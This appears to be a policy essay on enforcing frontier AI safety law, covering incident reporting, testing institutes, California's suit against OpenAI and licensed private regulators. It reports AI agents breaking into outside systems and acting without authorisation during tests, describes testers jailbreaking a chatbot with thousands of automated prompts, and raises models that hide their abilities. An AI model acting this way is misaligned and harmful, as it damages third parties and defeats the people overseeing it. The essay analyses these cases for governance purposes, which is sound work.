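
A company is penalized only if all of these steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If an authority has a 50% chance of learning about a violation, a 40% chance of investigating one it knows about, and a 50% chance of proving its case, the company faces a 10% chance of a penalty. A $1 million fine would then cost it $100,000 on average, far less than the $15 million a year it could save by ignoring the law in the earlier example. A European fine of $2.1 billion would cost it $210 million on average. If the authority learned about every violation, both averages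 would double, but even a certain fine of $1 million would be less than the company's savings.

### Reports that leave things out

The EU already requires companies to report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, but that the European Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

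The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. OpenAI wants to report its models' misbehaviour to the federal government and has offered to propose how to do so, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*.

An authority can learn more by questioning a company directly than by relying on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI admitted 80-odd losses of control to California's attorney general, more than it had made public and more than outside researchers had found, according to the state's complaint as described in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But OpenAI did the counting itself, so the state depends on how carefully the company looked.

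Outsiders can also detect some violations if the law gives them something to compare with a company's conduct. California's SB 53 makes companies publish their safety frameworks, so a group with no special access can check a release against the company's promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its latest model release, and OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

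### What government testers do

Governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of them trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a detailed answer. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports its findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses.

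The British institute has a yearly budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets about $10 million, roughly as much as OpenAI earns in an hour and a quarter. CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The AI minister, Narayan (2025), said in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the British institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025.

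These tests measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack, but they provide little information about how a company behaves. For example, a government tester who examined a finished OpenAI model in July 2026 would not have learned that staff had misread an alert about a different, experimental model.

Government testing can go wrong in the same way as company testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during the British institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute found no resulting harm outside the tests.

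### Why Anthropic could refuse the British institute

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations were given access.

No British law entitles the AI Security Institute to see a model, so Anthropic could refuse. The institute and CAISI both work through voluntary agreements. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get legal powers, the minister replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

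Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. According to Minval Politika, a news site that relayed the story, the company declined to comment to the Financial Times but had said the week before that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told Parliament only that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had the model.

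Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. Nobody has confirmed this, but Politico reported such a request three weeks later. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked both companies not to share their next models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of OpenAI's Astra before its public release in September.

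On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid difficulties in complying, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. That experience might also lead the company to keep its next model in the country without being asked.

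By October the British institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan attributed this to conversations with the US government, but warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A British law would improve the institute's position but not make it secure. Parliament could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, and most companies would probably comply to keep their British customers. But a company could stay out of Britain, or British law could require it to share a model that the White House had told it to withhold.

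### Europe's new powers

The EU was in a weaker position than Britain until last summer. By May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about an earlier Mythos model without getting access to it, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*).

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It sent its first binding requests for information in late August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according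 to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission is building secure facilities for such tests (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

Britain lacks the EU's power to evaluate models, but that power may not cover the models that caused the trouble. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

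If courts accept that reading, the law would start to apply only after containment had failed. The precautions that matter most come earlier, when the company designs the test and decides who will watch it. Officials may instead argue that the company failed to assess risks during internal research. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article from early December, reported that people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as such a failure. They expected formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

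### California's case against OpenAI

California has gone further in responding to the break-in than any other authority. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) around the end of that month, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November.

The suit makes two claims under general laws that predate frontier AI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission and misled people about its safety. OpenAI had assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The second claim is public nuisance, which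 California law defines as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

The misleading-statements allegation is probably easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. But such an allegation would not help against a company that had promised nothing. The nuisance claim addresses the danger itself, so it comes closer to dealing with harm to strangers. It would be harder for a court to decide, because the court would have to judge how much risky testing a community should tolerate when the damage so far has been modest.

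Bonta's office called the Hugging Face break-in one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", a figure that received much of the publicity. International Business Times UK points out that these were not 80 separately confirmed attacks. Some may have been minor. OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the break-in. The state points to an agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

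The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has revealed. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish a great deal and still leave out what an investigator asked for.

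No court has ruled on any of this. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also said that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep much of that evidence out of public view.

### What a subpoena can reach

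An evaluator's contract lists what the evaluator may see, whereas a subpoena demands everything on a subject and makes the company justify whatever it withholds. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), addressed to OpenAI in August, asks for every document about the July break-in and the tests that led to it, the name of everyone involved, and records of any other occasion on which an OpenAI model entered a system without permission.

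OpenAI must not destroy anything relevant. If a document no longer exists, the company must say who destroyed it, when and why. For each document it withholds as legally privileged, it must give the author, the recipients and the grounds. Whoever compiles the answers must supply an affidavit. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains no comparable requirements.

Alabama also asks for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. This could lead investigators to the people who know most. It would also have OpenAI list its internal critics, a few months before the company dismissed three safety researchers over alleged leaks. Without strong protection against retaliation, such a request could discourage employees from putting concerns in writing.

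The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). It reportedly also plans to question top executives. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

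The Federal Trade Commission's main legal tool is a ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The ban is better suited to protecting customers whom a company has misled than people with no connection to the company, such as those whose hospital an AI agent might attack. The commission's investigations can also take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

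California already had a safety agreement with OpenAI when the Hugging Face break-in happened. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit registered in Delaware with headquarters in California, so both states' attorneys general could review its 2025 reorganisation plan. That September they urged the company to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later cleared the plan after signing a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico).

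There is no public sign that either state has enforced these conditions. California's suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance claims instead. The agreement may have helped less visibly, since Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

The attorneys general had the most bargaining power before they approved OpenAI's restructuring plan, when the company needed their consent and they could ask for almost anything related to its charitable purpose. Investors then put in money on the assumption that the new structure would last, so a threat to undo it over one failed test would hardly be believable. A condition with a smaller penalty, such as a fixed payment for each model that skipped the committee's review, would be easier to use.

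### How much influence do the companies have?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of those it regulates. There is good evidence that AI companies try to influence the rules, but much less evidence that they have captured the people who enforce them.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a group that supported SB 53, says a sheriff came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his communications about the bill with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its court fight with Elon Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin called that case a pretext for intimidating critics, which OpenAI denied. Answering such a subpoena is expensive for a small organisation, whatever OpenAI's motive.

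Governments also depend on the industry for money. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California still sued OpenAI. That is fairly strong evidence that AI money hasn't captured the state, though we can't tell from it how many smaller cases officials decided not to bring.

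The testing institutes depend on the companies for access to the models they test. The British institute might soften its reports to keep that access, but so far it has reported major gaps in every leading model, which suggests it isn't holding back.

Secrecy makes it harder to rule out regulatory capture. The Trump administration has kept its AI security framework private, and groups on the left and right have asked it to publish the document (Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026)). In Britain, a parliamentary committee waited almost two months for an answer to its request to meet the AI Security Institute. Its chair complained that a public institution should not work with Parliament this way (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

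### When political priorities change

The June order against Anthropic shows that a government can have great power over an AI company and use it in ways the company can hardly plan for. The Commerce Department acted after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Access stopped for everyone, and the department lifted the order less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as one of several reversals. In the meantime, British experts who defend computer networks had lost a useful tool. If an order can be issued and lifted this quickly, a company learns more from it about current politics in Washington than about which safeguards to build.

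In September President Trump wrote that he would "only encourage AI" and leave law enforcement to rein things in if necessary. But his administration has tried to weaken some of the people who enforce the law. The FTC, which is investigating AI companies, has also argued for limiting what some states can require of them. Its proposed statement on state AI laws singles out Colorado's as one that federal rules may override.

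Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could make that dispute worse. The European Commission will therefore have to consider trade and security relations with the United States as well as the evidence.

Overlapping authorities give some protection if one of them loses interest. If the FTC did, California's suit would continue, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. However, a company may have to answer the same question many times. Courts also help, because a case doesn't end when a president changes his mind, and a company can challenge an order that an official can't justify.

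### What effective enforcement would take

Authorities need companies to keep records of their tests, including tests of models they never plan to release, because a subpoena can't recover information that was never recorded. OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests that led to the break-in. Investigators can still work from network traffic and saved files, but these may not show who knew what at the time.

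The law should define a reportable incident broadly enough to include a near miss. A committee of British MPs listed the lack of such reporting among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. With a standard count of every time a company lost control of an agent, California would have known in July what it learned months later.

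Employees need to be able to talk to an authority without losing their jobs or their shares. Former employees told the MPs that contracts and financial disincentives discourage people from raising concerns, and California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up. A private confidentiality agreement generally can't excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, but investigators have to know which witness to call. Whistleblower protection is very valuable to them because it helps them find out, and it costs the state much less than a laboratory staffed with testers.

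An authority also needs enough experts to understand the information it receives. The British institute has shown that a government can recruit them, although many took a pay cut to join. Under the MPs' proposal, the institute would supply technical evidence, a separate regulator would enforce the rules, and ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept. Companies might speak more openly to testers who can't fine them, but the regulator would need a right to see the test results.

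Finally, someone must be able to act before a court case is over. Four months passed between the break-in and California's lawsuit, and a judgment could take years. The MPs' proposed regulator could order a company to pause dangerous training or tests, or to delay a release. To avoid another episode like the one in June, the law could require the regulator to publish its reasons for any such order within a few days, let the company appeal quickly, and make the order expire unless a judge renewed it.

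## Can the state license private regulators instead?

It is hard to build a government agency that understands frontier AI well enough to supervise it, and an evaluator hired by a company has little power over that company. A licensed private regulator, a body that the state authorises to set safety rules for companies or check that they follow them, might avoid both problems. Recent laws and bills call such a body an independent verification organisation.

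### How a regulatory market works

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments can't turn a public demand for safe AI into technical rules fast enough, and that companies that write their own rules end up deciding how much risk everyone else must accept. It proposes that the government choose the outcome and private regulators work out how to achieve it. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

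One example deals with the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government first announces a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a paid contract with a licensed testing company. It then appoints experts to set a goal for the testers, who must establish with high confidence that even the most effective known attacks won't get the model to make terrorists better at producing certain toxins.

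Testing companies apply for licences by showing that their methods can meet this goal, and the experts license several of them. Each developer chooses a licensed company to design and run the tests. The experts keep checking the testers' work, replace the general goal with more exact ones as they learn, and suspend or revoke the licence of any tester that falls short.

Private regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, because every licence would require the same result. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in new ways of supervising AI, including the use of other AI systems. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a company could enter all those markets after dealing with one regulator.

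The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. A private regulator also decides whether the company's precautions are good enough.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit their clients once a year. Companies could choose whether to join. A company that met the standards couldn't be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.

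A company loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also doesn't cover a company's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply, whose providers don't pay for crimes that their customers commit. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an AI company can train a model to refuse a fraudster, while an electricity company can hardly tell what a customer is using the power for. Ball still wants developers to watch for misuse, but would have private regulators enforce this instead of juries. A milder version would limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. For larger harms, courts would presume that a certified company had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

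### Are private regulators cheaper and better informed?

Ball claims that private bodies and companies can agree on rules, monitor them and enforce them with lower transaction costs than a government agency. Ball cites Williamson's 1985 book for this but gives no figures, and Williamson's theory doesn't imply that private arrangements always cost less. Licensing also adds a layer of supervision, because somebody has to oversee the private regulators.

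A small increase in risk could outweigh any money saved by using private regulators. In the earlier example, direct regulation cost $350 million a year to operate and monitor, and left a 1% yearly risk of a $50 billion disaster. If private regulators did the same work for $320 million, a rise in that risk to 1.06% would cancel the $30 million saving.

Some indirect evidence supports Ball's second claim, that private regulators would know more about the companies than an agency would. METR has far deeper access at Anthropic than the British AI Security Institute does. But Anthropic chose to give METR that access, and a law could give government testers the same. The evidence shows that a skilled private body can learn a great deal, but not that it would learn more than an agency with a legal right of access.

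The evidence for private regulators is stronger on funding. Ball says Congress has underfunded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, although both parties support its work. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic testing. METR recently raised more than four times that amount. Ball doesn't claim the same advantage in hiring, because the British and American institutes both recruited able experts.

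Ball also expects private regulators to specialise, for instance in models that anyone can download, and thinks business customers will value certification. Both predictions seem plausible, but they are untested because no licensed regulator of frontier AI exists yet.

### Competing to be lenient

A company that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a strict regulator would cost a company $200 million a year and complying with a lenient one would cost $50 million. The lenient regulator could charge $100 million more in annual fees than the strict one and still save the company $50 million a year.

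The regulator has a similar temptation. Suppose it earns a profit of $10 million a year from each client and could attract two more by relaxing its standards, while losing its licence would cost it $200 million in future profits. Relaxing the standards is profitable unless it raises the annual chance of losing the licence by more than 10 percentage points. If the state revokes licences only after a disaster, and the chance of one is 2% a year, the regulator gains $20 million a year from leniency and expects to lose only $4 million.

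In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares private regulators hired by AI developers to the credit-rating agencies that competed for business before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil argues that legal protection for certified companies makes the problem worse, because they will do what earns the certificate instead of what would reduce the risk.

Ball's main safeguard against careless regulators is to punish their clients too. If a careless regulator's client causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and all its other clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore avoid a regulator with a lax reputation. But if that regulator served half the industry, the commission might hesitate to expose so many companies to lawsuits at once.

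In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government could also limit each regulator's share of the market and make it easy for companies to switch. Rival regulators would have a reason to report one another for cheating. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that public officials face temptations too, such as campaign money and later jobs in the industry, while a private regulator that fails loses its whole business. Hadfield concludes that capture by industry is probably no more likely than with a public agency, though that depends on the government noticing when a private regulator fails.

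Frontier AI may have too few companies for private regulators to compete over. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly support a market of regulators. They also expect licensing to make the government's job easier where it can supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But only six AI companies signed the White House accord, so the government would have about as many regulators to supervise as companies. A regulator with two clients would also lose half of them if it offended one.

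Ball suggests making regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff can come from the industry. This would reduce personal conflicts of interest but leave the regulators dependent on their clients' fees. The state could assign regulators to companies and pay the regulators from a common fund. The Indian experiment with pollution auditors supports this approach, but it would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

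### What the state has to measure

Hadfield argues that a government can judge results without knowing how to achieve them. That argument works well for self-driving cars, because officials can compare accident rates under different regulators, but it works badly for rare disasters. A regulator that allowed a 2% yearly risk of disaster instead of 1% would still probably go ten years without one, so a clean record would be very weak evidence of which regulator was better.

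The state would have to measure something more frequent. Its own testers could attack models that each private regulator had approved and count how often the attacks got past the safeguards. It could also compare near misses, or check how many serious flaws each regulator had overlooked. All of this requires access to the models and to records that companies and regulators can't edit.

The methods for assessing AI are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the outside audits in one federal proposal rely on methods that don't exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

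Weil argues that the case for licensing private regulators is circular. Governments would do it because they lack expertise, but they need expertise to tell a good regulator from a bad one, and if they had it, they would have much less reason to delegate. Hadfield replies that supervising regulators takes a different kind, or perhaps amount, of technical skill than supervising AI companies directly. This is convincing where a quick check can expose bad work, such as a safeguard that fails after ten attempts to break it. It is less convincing when regulators must be judged on whether their tests would catch a model that hides its abilities, because judging such a test takes almost the same skill as designing it.

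### Letting an insurer do the checking

Weil would require AI companies to carry liability insurance and let the insurers act as the private regulators. Unlike a paid auditor, an insurer would lose money if it approved a dangerous company. It could hire the same experts as any other private regulator, or pay an independent firm to assess the company. Each policy would cover a company's work as a whole, usually for a year, and a new frontier training run would trigger a new assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

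Weil finds a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, which isn't true of frontier AI.

Compulsory insurance addresses the leniency problem well for accidents an insurer can afford to cover. Weil acknowledges that it doesn't for the most extreme disasters, which would bankrupt the insurer too and so hardly affect the premium. For those disasters, Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight, so the government would still need experts on the worst dangers.

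Weil also argues that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary accidents and catastrophes. Better containment of tests would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and might also prevent a catastrophe. The overlap is probably smaller for biological weapons, where an insurer might receive no claims before the first disaster.

### A company that expects to change the world

Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports much of Ball's approach but doubts that its reward, protection from lawsuits, would work when it matters most. A company that believes its next model will transform the world may expect to become so rich and powerful that lawsuits would pose little threat. It would then have little reason to stay in a voluntary scheme, and the private regulator would have no authority to stop it.

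A compulsory scheme avoids part of this problem because the company can't leave. But a company that isn't afraid of lawsuits may not be afraid of fines either, so someone would still need the power to halt its work. Leicht also points out that companies join voluntary schemes to escape unpredictable lawsuits, so lawmakers who made liability law clearer and fairer would weaken that incentive.

In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Leicht also worries that governments will let their own expertise decline once private bodies do the daily work. Governments would still have to step in if a model became too dangerous for private oversight, and they could recognise such a model only by studying ordinary ones. So the public would have to pay for two sets of experts or risk having too few in government. Governments might also exempt models they consider important to national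 security, or require such costly protection of secrets that few private regulators could enter the market.

Supporters of licensing agree that it can't replace the state. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that only a government can legitimately decide how much risk the public should accept, set rules that bind every company, and grant or withdraw licences. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensing laws. Hadfield and Clark also accept that the state must hire more technical experts, and that licensing can't make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

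Their answer to Leicht therefore depends on public money. ArcaMax reports that an earlier federal draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, on top of licence fees. Third Way concludes that compulsory testing needs a properly funded CAISI, whether CAISI or private bodies run the tests.

### What legislatures have passed

Connecticut and California have both enacted voluntary schemes, but neither state had licensed anyone by early December 2026.

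Connecticut passed its law on 27 May, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a trial from July 2027 to June 2030 with at most five private verifiers. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The department can refuse an application, but the private body is the first to propose an answer to a question that Hadfield and Clark would leave to the government.

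The department can remove a verifier if a model the verifier approved causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, and that harm reveals a serious fault in the verifier's methods. The department must evaluate the trial by the end of 2028, 18 months after it starts. That is long enough to learn whether companies join, but not whether the scheme prevents rare disasters. The department must also run the trial within its existing budget.

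California's bill, SB 813, stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to change the legal protection the bill offered. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version of it on 9 September 2026, although Weil had written in July that it had failed again. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The state has until May 2027 to publish its requirements for verifiers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

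These laws offer much weaker legal protection than Ball proposed.

| Scheme | Effect of certification when someone sues | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Blocks claims over misuse by others | Proposal |
| Ohio bill | Court presumes reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise | Introduced |
| Connecticut | Company can use it as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage, but not against the state | Law; trial starts July 2027 |
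| California | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Law; takes effect January 2027 |

Weaker liability protection makes it easier for victims to sue but gives companies less reason to join. A second California law, AB 1405, will require auditors who check compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 2029. They may not assign anyone who, during the previous year, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. The law's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, still sees a possible conflict of interest because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom has asked experts whether verifiers should work inside the companies that develop the most powerful AI.

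The FRONTIER Act is the bill in Congress that comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a federal official would license verifiers, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one to judge whether its precautions reduce catastrophic risk enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says a separate auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework. The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and has not passed it.

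### When licensing would be the better choice

Licensing can improve on a plain contract fairly easily, because OpenAI could narrow the questions it gave its evaluators but not a goal that the state had written into their licences. For this to work, joining must be mandatory for the largest companies, and the private regulator must be free to report to the state without their consent. A voluntary scheme with a weak reward for joining would add little to an evaluation contract beyond a certificate.

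To improve on direct regulation, licensed private regulators would have to bring skills or money that an agency couldn't get, and checking their work would have to cost much less than doing it. Both conditions are more likely to hold in a market with hundreds of companies, such as those that build AI agents for banks, than among half a dozen frontier developers. A private regulator that also served smaller companies or several countries would depend less on any one client, though a frontier developer might still pay most of its fees.

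The state must also be able to close a bad regulator without leaving the companies it oversees unsupervised. Another regulator would need the old one's records and enough staff to take over, and a public agency might have to supervise the companies for a few months during the handover. That agency should have the power to halt a training run or a release even in normal times, because a private regulator and its client may both be wrong about the danger.

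## How did other hazardous industries fare with the same choice?

Other dangerous industries have tried several of these arrangements. Factories in India paid outside auditors, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary code, nuclear plants inspected one another, and Boeing employees approved parts of Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf.

### Who pays the pollution auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made many of its most polluting factories hire outside auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. The same firm could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a dishonest auditor. But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, much as AI companies choose their evaluators.

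Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, the researchers randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover an honest audit.

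Engineers from independent colleges also repeated a random fifth of the readings, coming unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took measurements at factories under the old rules. For fine particles in smoke, auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had wrongly passed 29% of readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take all the samples, so some auditors had probably made up their numbers.

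The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the improvement can't have come just from better auditors joining the experiment.

The factories also cut their pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits probably had more effect on the dirtiest factories because the board was more likely to act against them. It rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over a limit, but it usually gave a closure warning or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

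The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. About 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year under either system. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the engineers checking them might eventually collude.

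### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for others' mistakes. The industry's main trade association required all its members to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices.

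The codes let each company choose its own targets, as an AI company's safety framework does. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

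King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies that didn't. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

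King and Lenox suggest that membership in Responsible Care gave poor performers a respectable label and made it harder for outsiders to tell companies apart. Once the pressure eased, members had less reason to spend money on improvements. Cunningham's Australian study, *Policing Pollution* (1994), also found collective action problems in Responsible Care. When companies share a reputation, each can leave the expensive work to the others.

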